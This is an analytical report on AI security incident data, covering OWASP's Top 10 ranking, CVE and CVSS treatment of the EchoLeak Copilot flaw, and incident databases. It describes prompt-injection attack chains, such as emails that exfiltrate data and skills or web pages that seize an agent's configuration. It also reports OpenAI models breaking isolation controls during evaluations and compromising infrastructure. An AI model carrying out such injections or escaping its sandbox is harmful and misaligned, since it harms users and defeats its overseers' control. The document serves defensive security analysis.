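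The project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, then sorted them using classifiers, programs that assign text to categories. Of these, 6,639 had enough detail to categorize, and the other 1,075, about 14%, were excluded. The vote carried 75% of the weight and the records 25%, because the project leads did not want what they called "one noisy year of data" to override practitioners.

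OWASP calls all of these records incidents, but most of those from vulnerability databases describe flaws in products. The corpus therefore mixes flaws that researchers have found with cases where something went wrong.

*GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, another public dataset, available on PyPI, defines incidents broadly. It counts product vulnerabilities, laboratory attacks and red-team findings, and has an entry for each test in an automated scanner. The dataset's announcement, which has the same title, gives its size as 7,725 entries. That is close to OWASP's total, but the similar size doesn't show that they are the same collection.

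The rankings from the vote and the records differed most on two risks. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten in the records, which suggests that the project compared more than ten categories.

It is not obvious how prompt injection stayed first. The simplest way to combine the two rankings would be a weighted average, where a lower result is better:

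combined rank = 0.75 × rank by vote + 0.25 × rank by records

Prompt injection ranked first in the vote but outside the top ten in the records, so its best possible score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and the records fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure. If it ranked second in both, it would score 2.0 and take first place. It would still win if it ranked as low as seventh in the records, since 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25. A simple weighted average of ranks therefore doesn't fit the published result unless the reports of close agreement are badly wrong.

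A weighted average of scores could explain why prompt injection stayed first, because scores, unlike ranks, show how far ahead the winner was. Suppose voters gave prompt injection 9.5 out of 10 and Sensitive Information Disclosure 7, and the records translated into scores of 0.5 and 7. If the vote counts for 75% and the records for 25%, the combined scores are 7.25 and 7.0. With these weights, prompt injection wins if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the records.

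The project leads may also have used tiers or their own judgement. Help Net Security writes that the records could move an entry by "a tier", which might mean a group of ranks. ReversingLabs writes that the 75/25 balance determined every final rank, but Invicti gives OWASP's explanation for the missing injections as the main reason the entry kept first place. If a formula fixed every rank, that explanation came afterwards and did not affect the ranking. None of the three sources gives the formula, so the figures above are illustrations, not OWASP's own calculation.

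Misinformation's seventh-place finish is consistent with either method. For instance, if it came ninth in the vote and first in the records, its weighted average rank would be 7.0.

The vote has weaknesses too. Voters knew that prompt injection had topped the earlier editions, which may have influenced them. Companies that sell AI security also sponsor the project. A September press release from OWASP (2026) names four new sponsors and quotes executives of several security companies praising the list. As with Zenity's work on ATLAS, the commercial interest is a reason to want an independent check, though it doesn't make the result wrong. The incident records are the only such check OWASP has.

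### Why the records contain so few injections

OWASP explains the gap by a "defense effect". Teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so few clear cases reach a public database, and the count understates the danger. This may be true, but a low count can have several other causes. It is roughly the product of four quantities:

recorded injections = attempts × share that succeed × share that someone notices and publishes × share filed as prompt injection

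The invented figures below all give 50 recorded injections:

| Main cause of the low count | Attempts | Succeed | Noticed and published | Filed as injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good defences | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 50% |
| Few attacks | 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Under-reporting | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Filing under other risks | 100,000 | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Successful attacks range from 1,000 in the first two rows to 100,000 in the third. Readers can't tell from the count alone which row is closest to the truth.

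Good defences seem unlikely to fully explain why injections are nearly absent from the records. Developers do put a lot of work into filters and into training models to resist injection, and DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), a French-language blog post, credits preventive filters for the near-absence. But Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. The list's main advice is also to assume that attackers will fool the model and to build the application so that nothing important breaks when they do. That advice would be much less urgent if filters stopped nearly everything.

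A better version of the explanation is that a fooled model is limited in what it can do. If the email assistant can't send messages, an injection may fool the model without causing anything worth reporting. Such limits would reduce harmful incidents, but it is less clear that they would reduce records, because vulnerability databases include flaws that researchers find before any attacker does. Heavy interest in prompt injection could lead to more of these reports while making successful attacks rarer.

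The explanation also holds only if defences work much better against injection than against other risks. Companies presumably work hard to prevent data leaks as well, yet the vote and the records matched for Sensitive Information Disclosure. Invicti reads the low count as a sign that "the defenses are working", but this is hard to test on the count alone, because either a high or a low count could be taken as evidence that injection is dangerous.

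Prompt injections may be rare because criminals still have easier ways to steal data, such as using stolen passwords. ATLAS rates indirect injection as only "demonstrated", which is consistent with this but is weak evidence, because ATLAS also depends on attacks that someone noticed.

Incident databases miss many events of every kind, so under-reporting can explain prompt injection's low rank only if injections are missed more often than other incidents. That is plausible because in the email attack, the employee sees an ordinary summary and has no reason to complain, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer appears on the user's screen. This difference could help explain both of OWASP's gaps, with injection too low in the records and misinformation too high.

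The choice of sources could also favor Misinformation over prompt injection. Databases of AI harms include accidents, while prompt injection normally needs an attacker. An MIT overview of one such database, the AI Incident Database, found that only about half of its reported incidents were tagged as intentional. The intentional incidents presumably include many scams and deepfakes that involve no injection. Adding a source like this to the corpus gives Misinformation many more chances of a match.

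**Filing under other risks.** OWASP's ten categories are not all of the same kind. DCOD describes a diagram in the 2026 document that arranges them in three rings:

- The outer ring holds the ways in: prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning.
- The middle ring holds the conditions that carry an attack further, such as excessive agency and improper output handling.
- The centre holds the damage: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

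A single attack can fall under all three categories. The email theft starts with an injection, depends on excessive agency and ends in disclosure. A classifier that gives each record one category will probably label the theft as disclosure if the report focuses on the stolen mail. The spreadsheet attack that Chang and colleagues describe is even easier to misclassify, because OWASP's entry on Improper Output Handling now explicitly covers control sequences that reach a terminal.

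This explanation fits the high rank of Misinformation in the records, since people tend to report the damage they see. Unbounded Consumption fits less well because, although it is also a form of damage, Help Net Security attributes its rise to the voters, not the records. If filing were the main problem, the records should also undercount poisoning and supply chain attacks. A full table of the records by category would show whether they do.

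The classifiers may also have missed injections that the records plainly described. Random mistakes probably wouldn't push the most common risk out of the top ten, but a consistent mistake could, such as recognising injection only when a report used the term. The 1,075 discarded records are also enough to change the order, since the 6,639 classified records would come to only about 600 per category if spread evenly over eleven categories. Reports of injections could easily lack detail, because the people writing them may not know what text the model read.

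### What data would separate the explanations

Filing and classifier error would be the easiest to check, because the records come from public databases. Two people could independently read a random sample of the 7,714 records, including some that the classifiers discarded, and note how each attack began separately from the damage it did. The PyPI dataset already has separate fields for attack method and impact, and it lets one record belong to several OWASP categories. A sample of 400 would be large enough for a first answer. If 5% of those records involved injection, the margin of error would be about plus or minus two percentage points. If the share were far above the classifiers' figure, labelling would account for much of the gap and the defence effect for less of it.

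Testing whether prompt injections are under-reported requires private information. Firms that investigate breaches could publish the share of their AI cases that began with an injection, without naming clients. If that share were much higher than the share in public records, some injections would be missing from those records. These firms only see attacks that somebody noticed, so they would also need to search the logs of some systems where no one had reported a problem.

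To test the defence effect, companies would have to count attempted injections as well as successful ones. They would learn most by comparing similar applications with and without a particular defence, monitored in the same way over the same period. If attempts were common in both groups but succeeded mostly in the undefended applications, OWASP's explanation would have good support. If attempts were rare in both groups, the voters would have overestimated how often attackers currently use prompt injection, though it could still deserve a high rank for the damage it might do.

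## How is a single vulnerability reported, numbered and scored?

Most of the records OWASP counted came from vulnerability databases, where an entry usually begins when someone finds a flaw in a product. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor and publishes it after an agreed time, normally once there is a fix. The public record then includes a CVE number for the flaw, a CWE number for its type of weakness and a severity score, usually on the CVSS scale.

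EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that closely resembles the email assistant example, went through the whole procedure in 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could include confidential material in its answer in a form that reached the attacker without anyone clicking anything.

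### From report to publication

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, give most of the dates below, and GCVE (2025), a public copy of the CVE record, supplies the rest:

- January 2025: Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, builds a working demonstration and reports it to Microsoft.
- 9 April: Microsoft reserves the number CVE-2025-32711.
- May: Microsoft fixes the flaw on its own servers, so customers have nothing to install.
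- 11 June: Microsoft publishes the record and Aim Labs publishes its research.
- 14 June: CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds its own assessment, which lists no known exploitation.

According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft had a fix ready by April but held it back when its engineers found more flaws in May. Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss thought the total time was on the "very high side", but other cases suggest it was not unusual. Microsoft took from February to July 2024 to fix an earlier Copilot flaw, also exploited through an email, according to *Trust No AI* (2024). OpenAI was quicker to fix ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) dates the report to June 2025 and the fix to early August.

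Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from a production system. Microsoft found no customer whose data had been stolen, and a 2024 flaw could also leak a user's mail. Willison, in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says a dozen products had already had flaws of this kind. EchoLeak was new because, unlike the 2024 attack, it did not need the user to click a link.

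Microsoft issued the number itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation the CVE programme authorises to assign numbers. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that there are more than 530 of these authorities. This spreads the work, but it also means a large vendor usually decides whether a flaw in its own product qualifies for a number and how to describe it.

### What the EchoLeak record leaves out

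In its one-sentence description, Microsoft attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" and says an unauthorised attacker could use it to disclose information over a network. The field for the affected version contains a dash, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers never see a version number. The record does not credit anyone with finding the flaw. In August 2025 the CVE programme added a link to Aim Labs' report, which has most of the useful detail.

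A reader of the record alone would not learn:

- that the attack was a prompt injection, or that it arrived by email;
- which safeguards failed (Reddy and Gujral count three, including a filter for injected instructions);
- how often the attack worked;
- how long the flaw had existed before January 2025;
- how a company could check its logs for signs of an attack.

The record also uses a single number for the several attack chains described in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025).

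Other records of prompt injection are more informative. GCVE's *CWE-1427* reproduces the record for CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in the software development platform GitLab. In it, GitLab names prompt injection, explains that an attacker could extract the contents of a private issue, and lists the affected versions. Customers can check their own version against that list and upgrade. With EchoLeak, customers had nothing to upgrade, so its record is mainly useful for teaching other people about the flaw, and its one vague sentence does little to teach them.

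The wording may also help explain why OWASP found so few prompt injections in its records. EchoLeak is probably the best-known prompt injection flaw in any product, but a program searching its CVE description for "prompt injection" would find nothing. Microsoft described a later Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-59252, similarly, mentioning only "command injection". Two records can't fully explain OWASP's low count, but they show that a classifier could easily miss a prompt injection even when the vendor has published it.

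### Which weakness is it?

MITRE maintains the CWE list of weakness types. Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, dates from November 2024 and is titled "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that stops the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's instructions.

The entry is listed under CWE-77, command injection, and uses the same term, "neutralise". In older weaknesses such as SQL injection, certain characters can end the data and begin a command, and a developer neutralises them by marking them as ordinary text, but there is no such list of characters for a prompt.

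MITRE acknowledges in the entry that a model often cannot tell which instructions are malicious, yet it rates "proper sanitization" of user input as highly effective. These two claims are hard to reconcile. Sanitising does work in the entry's first example, where a small application asks a model to explain the difference between two CWE numbers and an attacker adds a request for a pirate-style poem about a parrot. The developer fixes this by accepting only "CWE-" followed by digits. Such a rule works well for a field with a fixed format, but nobody could write one for email.

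The second example is weaker. Its system prompt contains a secret token, and the suggested fix is to add a sentence telling the model not to reveal it. MITRE then recommends the better solution of keeping secrets out of the prompt.

It is also unclear whether EchoLeak belongs under CWE-1427. MITRE's notes say that indirect injection may need a different entry if the real problem is building prompts from sources the product should not have trusted. Microsoft first used CWE-77, which still appears in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute. By February 2026 Microsoft had changed it to CWE-74, an even broader entry for injection of any kind.

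As a result, a search by weakness type also misses EchoLeak. In mid-November 2026, *CWE-1427*, the prompt injection page run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, listed only 29 CVE records. The whole CVE list had about 327,000 records earlier that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The count of 29 reflects how often people choose this label and is a poor measure of how common the flaw is.

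In April 2026, MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* listed no weakness about poisoned training data. Four of its 17 entries were specific to AI, and the other 13 were ordinary software weaknesses that often turn up in AI products. MITRE noted there that it was still difficult to separate common AI attacks from the underlying weaknesses. In October, version 5.0 of the CWE list added 16 weaknesses and a way to record the phase of an AI system's life cycle, as described in MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). The prompt injection entry now uses this to show that the weakness can enter during training.

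### When does an AI flaw get a number?

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe the programme as a voluntary effort to identify and catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. The programme treats a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. EchoLeak qualifies because it was in a named product and exposed confidential data.

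A model's general tendency to follow injected instructions is a harder case. The CVE Board minutes record the view of an AI working group drafting guidance on the subject that most issues arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* takes the same position in its title.

A vulnerability number is more useful when it is assigned to an application than to the underlying language model. Every current language model can follow an injected instruction, so a number for that weakness would apply to nearly every AI product without helping owners decide what to change. The harm also depends on the application's tools, which its owner can remove or restrict.

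The policy has drawbacks, though. If a model update made injections succeed twice as often in a thousand applications, the programme would have to record this single cause a thousand times or not at all. A developer choosing between two models also can't learn from CVE records that one resists injection much better than the other, and has to rely on test results instead.

Some demonstrations don't qualify either. The CVE Program's guidance for AI researchers who join a pilot as numbering authorities is not to assign a number if the vulnerable installation is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. This rule would probably exclude a researcher's attack on an unsafe agent they built in a laboratory. Under the same guidance, a public disclosure that meets the criteria should get a number, however minor the flaw is.

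A poisoned dataset often fails to qualify for a CVE identifier because malicious web pages are not a flaw in a product, and outsiders can rarely link them to a particular product. A released model with a known backdoor would have a stronger claim, since a backdoor in conventional software has received an identifier. In March 2024, Red Hat assigned CVE-2024-3094 to a backdoor that somebody had planted in xz, a widely used compression tool. But people could name the affected versions of xz and install a clean one, which is much harder with a model.

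### How the severity score works

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns a few multiple-choice answers into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, maintains it. Under version 3.1, Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 ("critical"), while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, gave it 7.5 ("high"). They agreed on six of the eight answers:

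| Question | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on the network (0.85) | Same |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity (0.77) | Same |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None (0.85) | Same |
| Must a user take part? | No (0.85) | Same |
| Does the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
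| Loss of integrity | Low (0.22) | None (0) |
| Loss of availability | None (0) | None (0) |

The first four answers give the exploitability part of the score, which is the same for both:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

For NVD, the impact part is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.6, and the sum is 7.5. Microsoft's answers lead to a different formula, because harm that spreads to other components counts for more:

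combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) ≈ 0.657

impact ≈ 7.52 × (0.657 − 0.029) ≈ 4.7

score ≈ 1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

(The full formula also subtracts a small term, which makes no difference here.) Changing only NVD's answer about spread would raise its score to 8.6, and changing only its answer about integrity would raise it to 8.2. The dispute about spread is over whether Copilot and the employee's files are one system or two. This is the old difficulty of locating an injection flaw, and here it can move the score from "high" to "critical".

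Both assessors also answered that no user needs to take part. No one has to click anything, but an employee must ask Copilot a question that makes it retrieve the email. A stricter assessor could count that as taking part, which would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5. CVSS 4.0 handles this better because it has a separate answer for users who take part passively by doing their ordinary work.

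### Where the score strains

CVSS has no field for a success rate. The closest is attack complexity, which is low if the attacker can expect repeatable success and high if success depends on conditions outside their control. An injection that works one time in five could be rated low or high. With Microsoft's values for the other fields, low complexity gives a score of 9.3 and high complexity gives 7.5. An attack that works one time in a hundred would also score 7.5 under high complexity.

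The success rate of a single attempt may also be misleading. If each email has a 20% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 99% chance of at least one success. With a 1% chance per email, the figure is about 18%. An assessor would need to know how many attempts the attacker can make before somebody notices. To deal with the randomness, Chang and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft's security response centre, label an attack by what it is designed to do and report the results of each run separately. A CVE record could include the same information, but only if the finder had tested the attack repeatedly.

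The second strain comes from tools. MITRE describes the consequences of prompt injection as "entirely contextual", and CVSS gives very different results for the same injected email depending on what the assistant can do. The following scores are illustrations, with EchoLeak's first four answers and no spread beyond the component:

| What the assistant can do | Losses | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|
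| Write summaries for the user | Integrity low | 5.3 |
| Also read the whole mailbox and send mail | Confidentiality high, integrity low | 8.2 |
| Also run code on the company's server | All three high | 9.8 |

A vendor that sells one assistant with optional tools has to choose one of these rows for the public score. CVSS lets customers recalculate the score for their own setup, but they have to know which tools are switched on, and many people will just read the published number.

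Different versions of CVSS don't agree on the ranking of flaws either. CIRCL reproduces two records from November 2026. One is for a monitoring product whose chat assistant could reveal its system prompt. The other is for an injection flaw in a program called DeepSeek-Reasonix, which appears to involve running commands, judging by the title of the linked write-up. The two flaws score 4.3 and 6.3 under version 3.1, but both score 5.3 under version 4.0.

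The DeepSeek-Reasonix record also shows that some injection flaws fit the conventional format well. It lists the faulty file and function, the affected versions and the fixed version.

Scores can be adjusted for known exploits and available fixes, but the result is still not very specific. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) shows that the later Copilot flaw got the same answers as EchoLeak, with a base score of 9.3 and an adjusted score of 8.1 because there was an official fix and no known exploit. Another common measure, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026 it gave EchoLeak about 7%, higher than 94% of other flaws. A security team that sorts its work by EPSS would put EchoLeak near the top of its list, even though Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the software 18 months earlier.

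### A score for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add what CVSS lacks. Its 2025 draft, version 0.5, starts from the CVSS score and adds a second score for the agent. An assessor rates ten features of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and unpredictability, at 0, 0.5 or 1 each. The formula is:

AIVSS = (CVSS base score + sum of the ten ratings) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier

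The multiplier lowers the result if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

This makes the tools visible, but averaging the two scores makes a serious flaw in a simple assistant look milder under AIVSS than under CVSS. If an assessor gave Copilot a total of 5 out of 10, EchoLeak's 9.3 would fall to 7.15 even before the multiplier, although the stolen mail is the same. The agent score can raise a CVSS score of 9.3 only if the agent gets nearly full marks on all ten features.

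CVSS and AIVSS also treat randomness in opposite ways. An unreliable attack can get a lower CVSS score through the attack complexity metric, while an unpredictable agent raises an AIVSS score by at most half a point. Both choices are defensible, because an unreliable attack is harder to use and an unpredictable agent is harder to test. However, neither score measures how often the attack works.

A useful test of AIVSS would have several assessors independently score the same 20 or 30 flaws. If they disagreed more than they do with CVSS, the ten extra ratings would be adding noise. The test should also check whether AIVSS ranks the flaws better than CVSS does, for example by comparing both rankings with the damage a red team could do with each flaw.

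### What companies accept

A vendor's disclosure policy and its bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for reports, affect which flaws reach this stage. Most of the companies distinguish security flaws, which expose somebody else's data or account, from model safety problems, such as a chatbot producing forbidden content.

- Microsoft has published CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services since June 2024, even when customers have nothing to install. EchoLeak got its number under this policy.
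- OpenAI (2025) set out its policy in November 2025. It assigns numbers to flaws that outsiders report and that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. The policy does not cover flaws that its own staff find through their standard security work, so these may leave no public trace.
- Google opened a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. It pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data, including by indirect injection, but not for jailbreaks.
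- Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in May 2025 for universal jailbreaks, which work across many dangerous questions. This programme is for the kind of report that Google's excludes.

Under rules like Google's, an indirect injection is worth reporting if the finder can show harm to another person. This is sensible for a company with limited staff, but it discourages people from reporting injections that work reliably when the system doesn't yet have a tool they could misuse to cause harm. If the company later adds such a tool, the same injection becomes a serious flaw.

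Staff time became a bigger problem in 2026. Cybersecurity Dive describes vendors struggling with a flood of vulnerability reports, some of them completely inaccurate, and GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers by August. In the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026), participants also reported sharply higher workloads. Prompt injections are hard to triage under this pressure because, if a reported attack fails on the first try, the person checking it can't tell whether the report is false or the model happened to give a different answer.

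### Proposals for a wider system

Some researchers want a procedure that also covers flaws outside the usual definition of security. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that a vendor can dismiss a report by saying the model was never meant to do what the finder expected. It proposes that developers publish a fuller account of a model's intended behaviour, against which reports can be judged, and that an independent panel settle disputes. For injection, such an account could state that text from an outside sender must never cause the assistant to send mail, so a finder would only have to show that it did.

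*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for flaw reports, company programmes with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers who follow the rules, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer it may concern. The CVE system handles this kind of sharing badly. An injection or jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, but someone who reports it to one vendor has no easy way to warn the rest.

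In April 2025, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on services from several AI companies, after contacting the companies. This suggests that existing coordination methods can handle a flaw shared by several companies' models, even where CVE numbering can't.

The broader proposals have been only partly adopted. OpenAI now numbers flaws in its own products, and CISA said in 2026 that AI companies would have a bigger role in the CVE programme. Both changes bring AI companies into the existing security system, whereas Cattell, Longpre and their colleagues wanted to widen what that system accepts. Taking part is still voluntary, except where laws require reporting.

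## What do incident records show, and what do they miss?

Incident records confirm that people attack AI systems outside laboratories, but they contain only a few data poisoning cases and can't show how common any attack is. Besides real attacks on AI systems, the main collections include researchers' demonstrations, accidents and crimes committed with the help of AI.

### The main collections

The usual public sources of incident records are the ATLAS case studies, the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and OWASP's periodic round-ups of exploits.

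| Collection | Who can submit | What counts | How entries are checked | Deliberate attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS case studies | Anyone | An attack involving an AI system, real or staged | Automatic format check, then MITRE's review | Nearly all entries, but many attackers are researchers |
| AIID | Anyone | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | Editors compare the report with the definition | A minority, with no reliable count |
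| AVID | Outside contributors | A flaw in security, ethics or performance | Entries cite public sources | Mixed with bias and quality problems |
| OWASP round-ups | OWASP's volunteers choose the cases | A published exploit that uses or targets generative AI | The posts rely on the original reports | Mixed with attacks made using AI |

ATLAS is the closest thing to a list of attacks on AI systems. Its data file labels each case study as an "incident" or an "exercise" (a test or demonstration), so readers interested in real attackers have to filter by that label. ATLAS also includes the SesameOp case, in which the attacker only used an AI service to relay commands, so its entries aren't strictly limited to attacks on AI systems.

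The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, maintains the AIID. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists among the database's cases a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that set off a "flash crash", neither of which needed an attacker. The word "alleged" in the AIID's definition also matters, because the editors decide whether a report fits the definition but don't investigate whether it is true.

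AVID is much smaller. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports of concrete cases. One of the two reports from 2025 describes a real flaw but no attack. In that case, a model's sentiment rating for "This film was filmed in [country]" changes depending on the country.

### What mixing does to the counts

By March 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents. That is about four reports per incident, so the number of reports largely reflects press attention. Nearly every incident has a date, a description and the name of the organisation that allegedly ran the system. The fields for attacker intent and cause of failure are optional, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that contributors fill them in inconsistently. A search for deliberate attacks therefore misses any that contributors did not label as deliberate.

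Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 AIID incidents from 30 May to 17 November 2025 into nine categories. He gives figures for three of them, and subtraction gives the last row:

| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 81 | 61% |
| Unreliable outputs | 36 | 27% |
| Supply chain | 7 | 5% |
| Poisoning, privacy, adversarial inputs, bias, drift and theft of intellectual property, combined | 9 | 7% |

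The misuse category includes prompt injection, but also jailbreaks, deepfakes, disinformation and employees' use of unapproved AI tools, so anywhere from none to all 81 of its incidents could be prompt injections. Poisoning accounts for at most nine incidents, and possibly none.

Even these percentages need a recount before anyone relies on them. Elsewhere in the paper, Huwyler gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, which doesn't match his results.

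Larger totals can be just as misleading. Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis of 500 attacks from a dataset with ATLAS in its name, but ATLAS had only 57 case studies in May 2026, so most of the 500 can't be ATLAS case studies.

A break-in from July 2026 is hard to classify under any scheme. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) recounts OpenAI's statement that its models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had separately reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. The event easily meets the AIID's definition of an incident, but it provides no evidence about prompt injection or poisoning because no outsider had attacked OpenAI's models. Since both companies reported it, a tally of company announcements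 would also count it twice.

### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's applications and files without continuous supervision. On 9 February 2026, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four cases, each of which also became an ATLAS case study:

- **25 January (AML.CS0048).** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the public internet. He or she could read passwords and keys for connected services in the configuration file, and got full control of the container (the isolated environment in which the agent ran) by typing requests into the chat.
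- **26 January (AML.CS0049).** Researchers uploaded a "skill", an add-on for the agent, to a public registry called ClawdHub. A prompt hidden inside it could make the agent run any code on the user's computer. The researchers also exploited flaws in the registry's interface to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- **1 February (AML.CS0050).** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could change the agent's settings, switch off its requests for confirmation and run commands on the host computer. This flaw has a number, CVE-2026-25253.
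- **3 February (AML.CS0051).** The security company HiddenLayer built a web page with an indirect prompt injection that imitated the agent's own control markers. The agent ran a script, and the script added instructions to its future system prompts, through which an attacker could keep sending it commands.

MITRE mapped the cases to ATLAS techniques and combined them in one graph to find the steps that recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls these "chokepoint techniques". The idea is that if several attacks depend on the same step, a defender who blocks it stops them all. MITRE named three common steps:

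| Recurring step | What it does in OpenClaw | Mitigations MITRE lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, direct or indirect | Text in a chat, web page or skill steers the agent | Filters, and limits on tool use while the agent handles untrusted data |
| Invoking the agent's tools | The agent runs commands, sends data out or deletes files | Human approval and narrower permissions |
| Changing the agent's configuration | The agent's own security features go off | "Still Under Investigation" |

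The report came out six days after the last case, much faster than the CVE process for EchoLeak. It also has more useful detail for defenders than a CVE description does. A company that missed the web page in the HiddenLayer attack could still look for unexpected tool calls and changes to the system prompt.

All four cases that MITRE calls "critical incidents" came from security researchers, and the report identifies no victim. The exposed control panels come closest to an incident, since they belonged to real users and held real credentials. The other three cases demonstrate what an attacker could do.

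Four cases from ten days are a weak basis for finding chokepoints, because a technique that recurs in them may be one that attackers need or one that researchers were interested in testing at the time. MITRE also treats a technique's maturity as a rough guide to its real-world likelihood, but most of the ratings in the report are "demonstrated", which doesn't require use by an attacker outside research. The report also describes seven new techniques as unique to OpenClaw while saying that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere, which is a contradiction as written.

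Later accounts can make the evidence sound stronger than it was. Sixteen days after MITRE's report, security company Adversa AI's post *OpenClaw attacks* (2026) described the same material as "four confirmed attack cases", which a reader could easily take to mean four attacks by criminals.

Criminals have attacked OpenClaw users in a campaign that MITRE's four cases don't cover. Trellix, a security vendor, reports that they used the skill registry to spread malware called NovaStealer. The user sees a fake problem and a command that supposedly fixes it, and pastes the command into a terminal. Because this tricks the person, it could work without any language model. Trellix calls it "supply chain poisoning", but nobody tampered with training data, so it isn't data poisoning, and neither is the "poisoned" skill in MITRE's report. Trellix also lists indirect prompt injection through emails and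 documents among the methods currently used against OpenClaw, which is closer to the email assistant example.

### Was Tay a case of data poisoning?

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from the people who talked to it. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, and it began posting similar ones. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Both ATLAS and the AIID include the case, and ATLAS classifies it as training data poisoning.

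Some of Tay's worst posts came from its "repeat after me" function, which let a user make it post an offensive sentence by supplying the sentence. This was misuse of a feature, and it would have worked without any training from users.

Tay's offensive replies to other people are better evidence of poisoning. If abusive conversations changed how Tay answered someone who had said nothing offensive, the abusers had tampered with the data it learned from and made it misbehave, which meets the definition. The ATLAS case study connects the two routes by describing the repeat function as one way users skewed Tay's data.

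Microsoft's chatbot Tay was probably poisoned, since it was built to learn from conversations and its replies to users other than the attackers got worse. It is unclear how much of the damage came from learning. To find out, Microsoft would have to compare Tay's replies to the same harmless messages before and after the attack, and its public explanation included no such comparison.

### How many poisoning attacks are confirmed?

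To confirm a poisoning attack, an investigator has to show that somebody planted data deliberately, that a model learned from it and that the model's behaviour changed as a result. The three real cases in the NIST taxonomy meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Case | Deliberate? | Did a model learn from the data? | Did its behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Yes, by Microsoft's account | Probably | Yes, though some posts were mere repetition |
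| Gmail spam filter, 2017–18 | Yes. Google described at least four large campaigns to report spam as legitimate mail | Probably, since the filter learns from users' reports | Google gave no public measure of the effect |
| VirusTotal, 2020 | Probably. Somebody uploaded many altered copies of one ransomware program in a short time | Unclear | Files that would not run still got the ransomware label, but the effect on any trained model is unclear |

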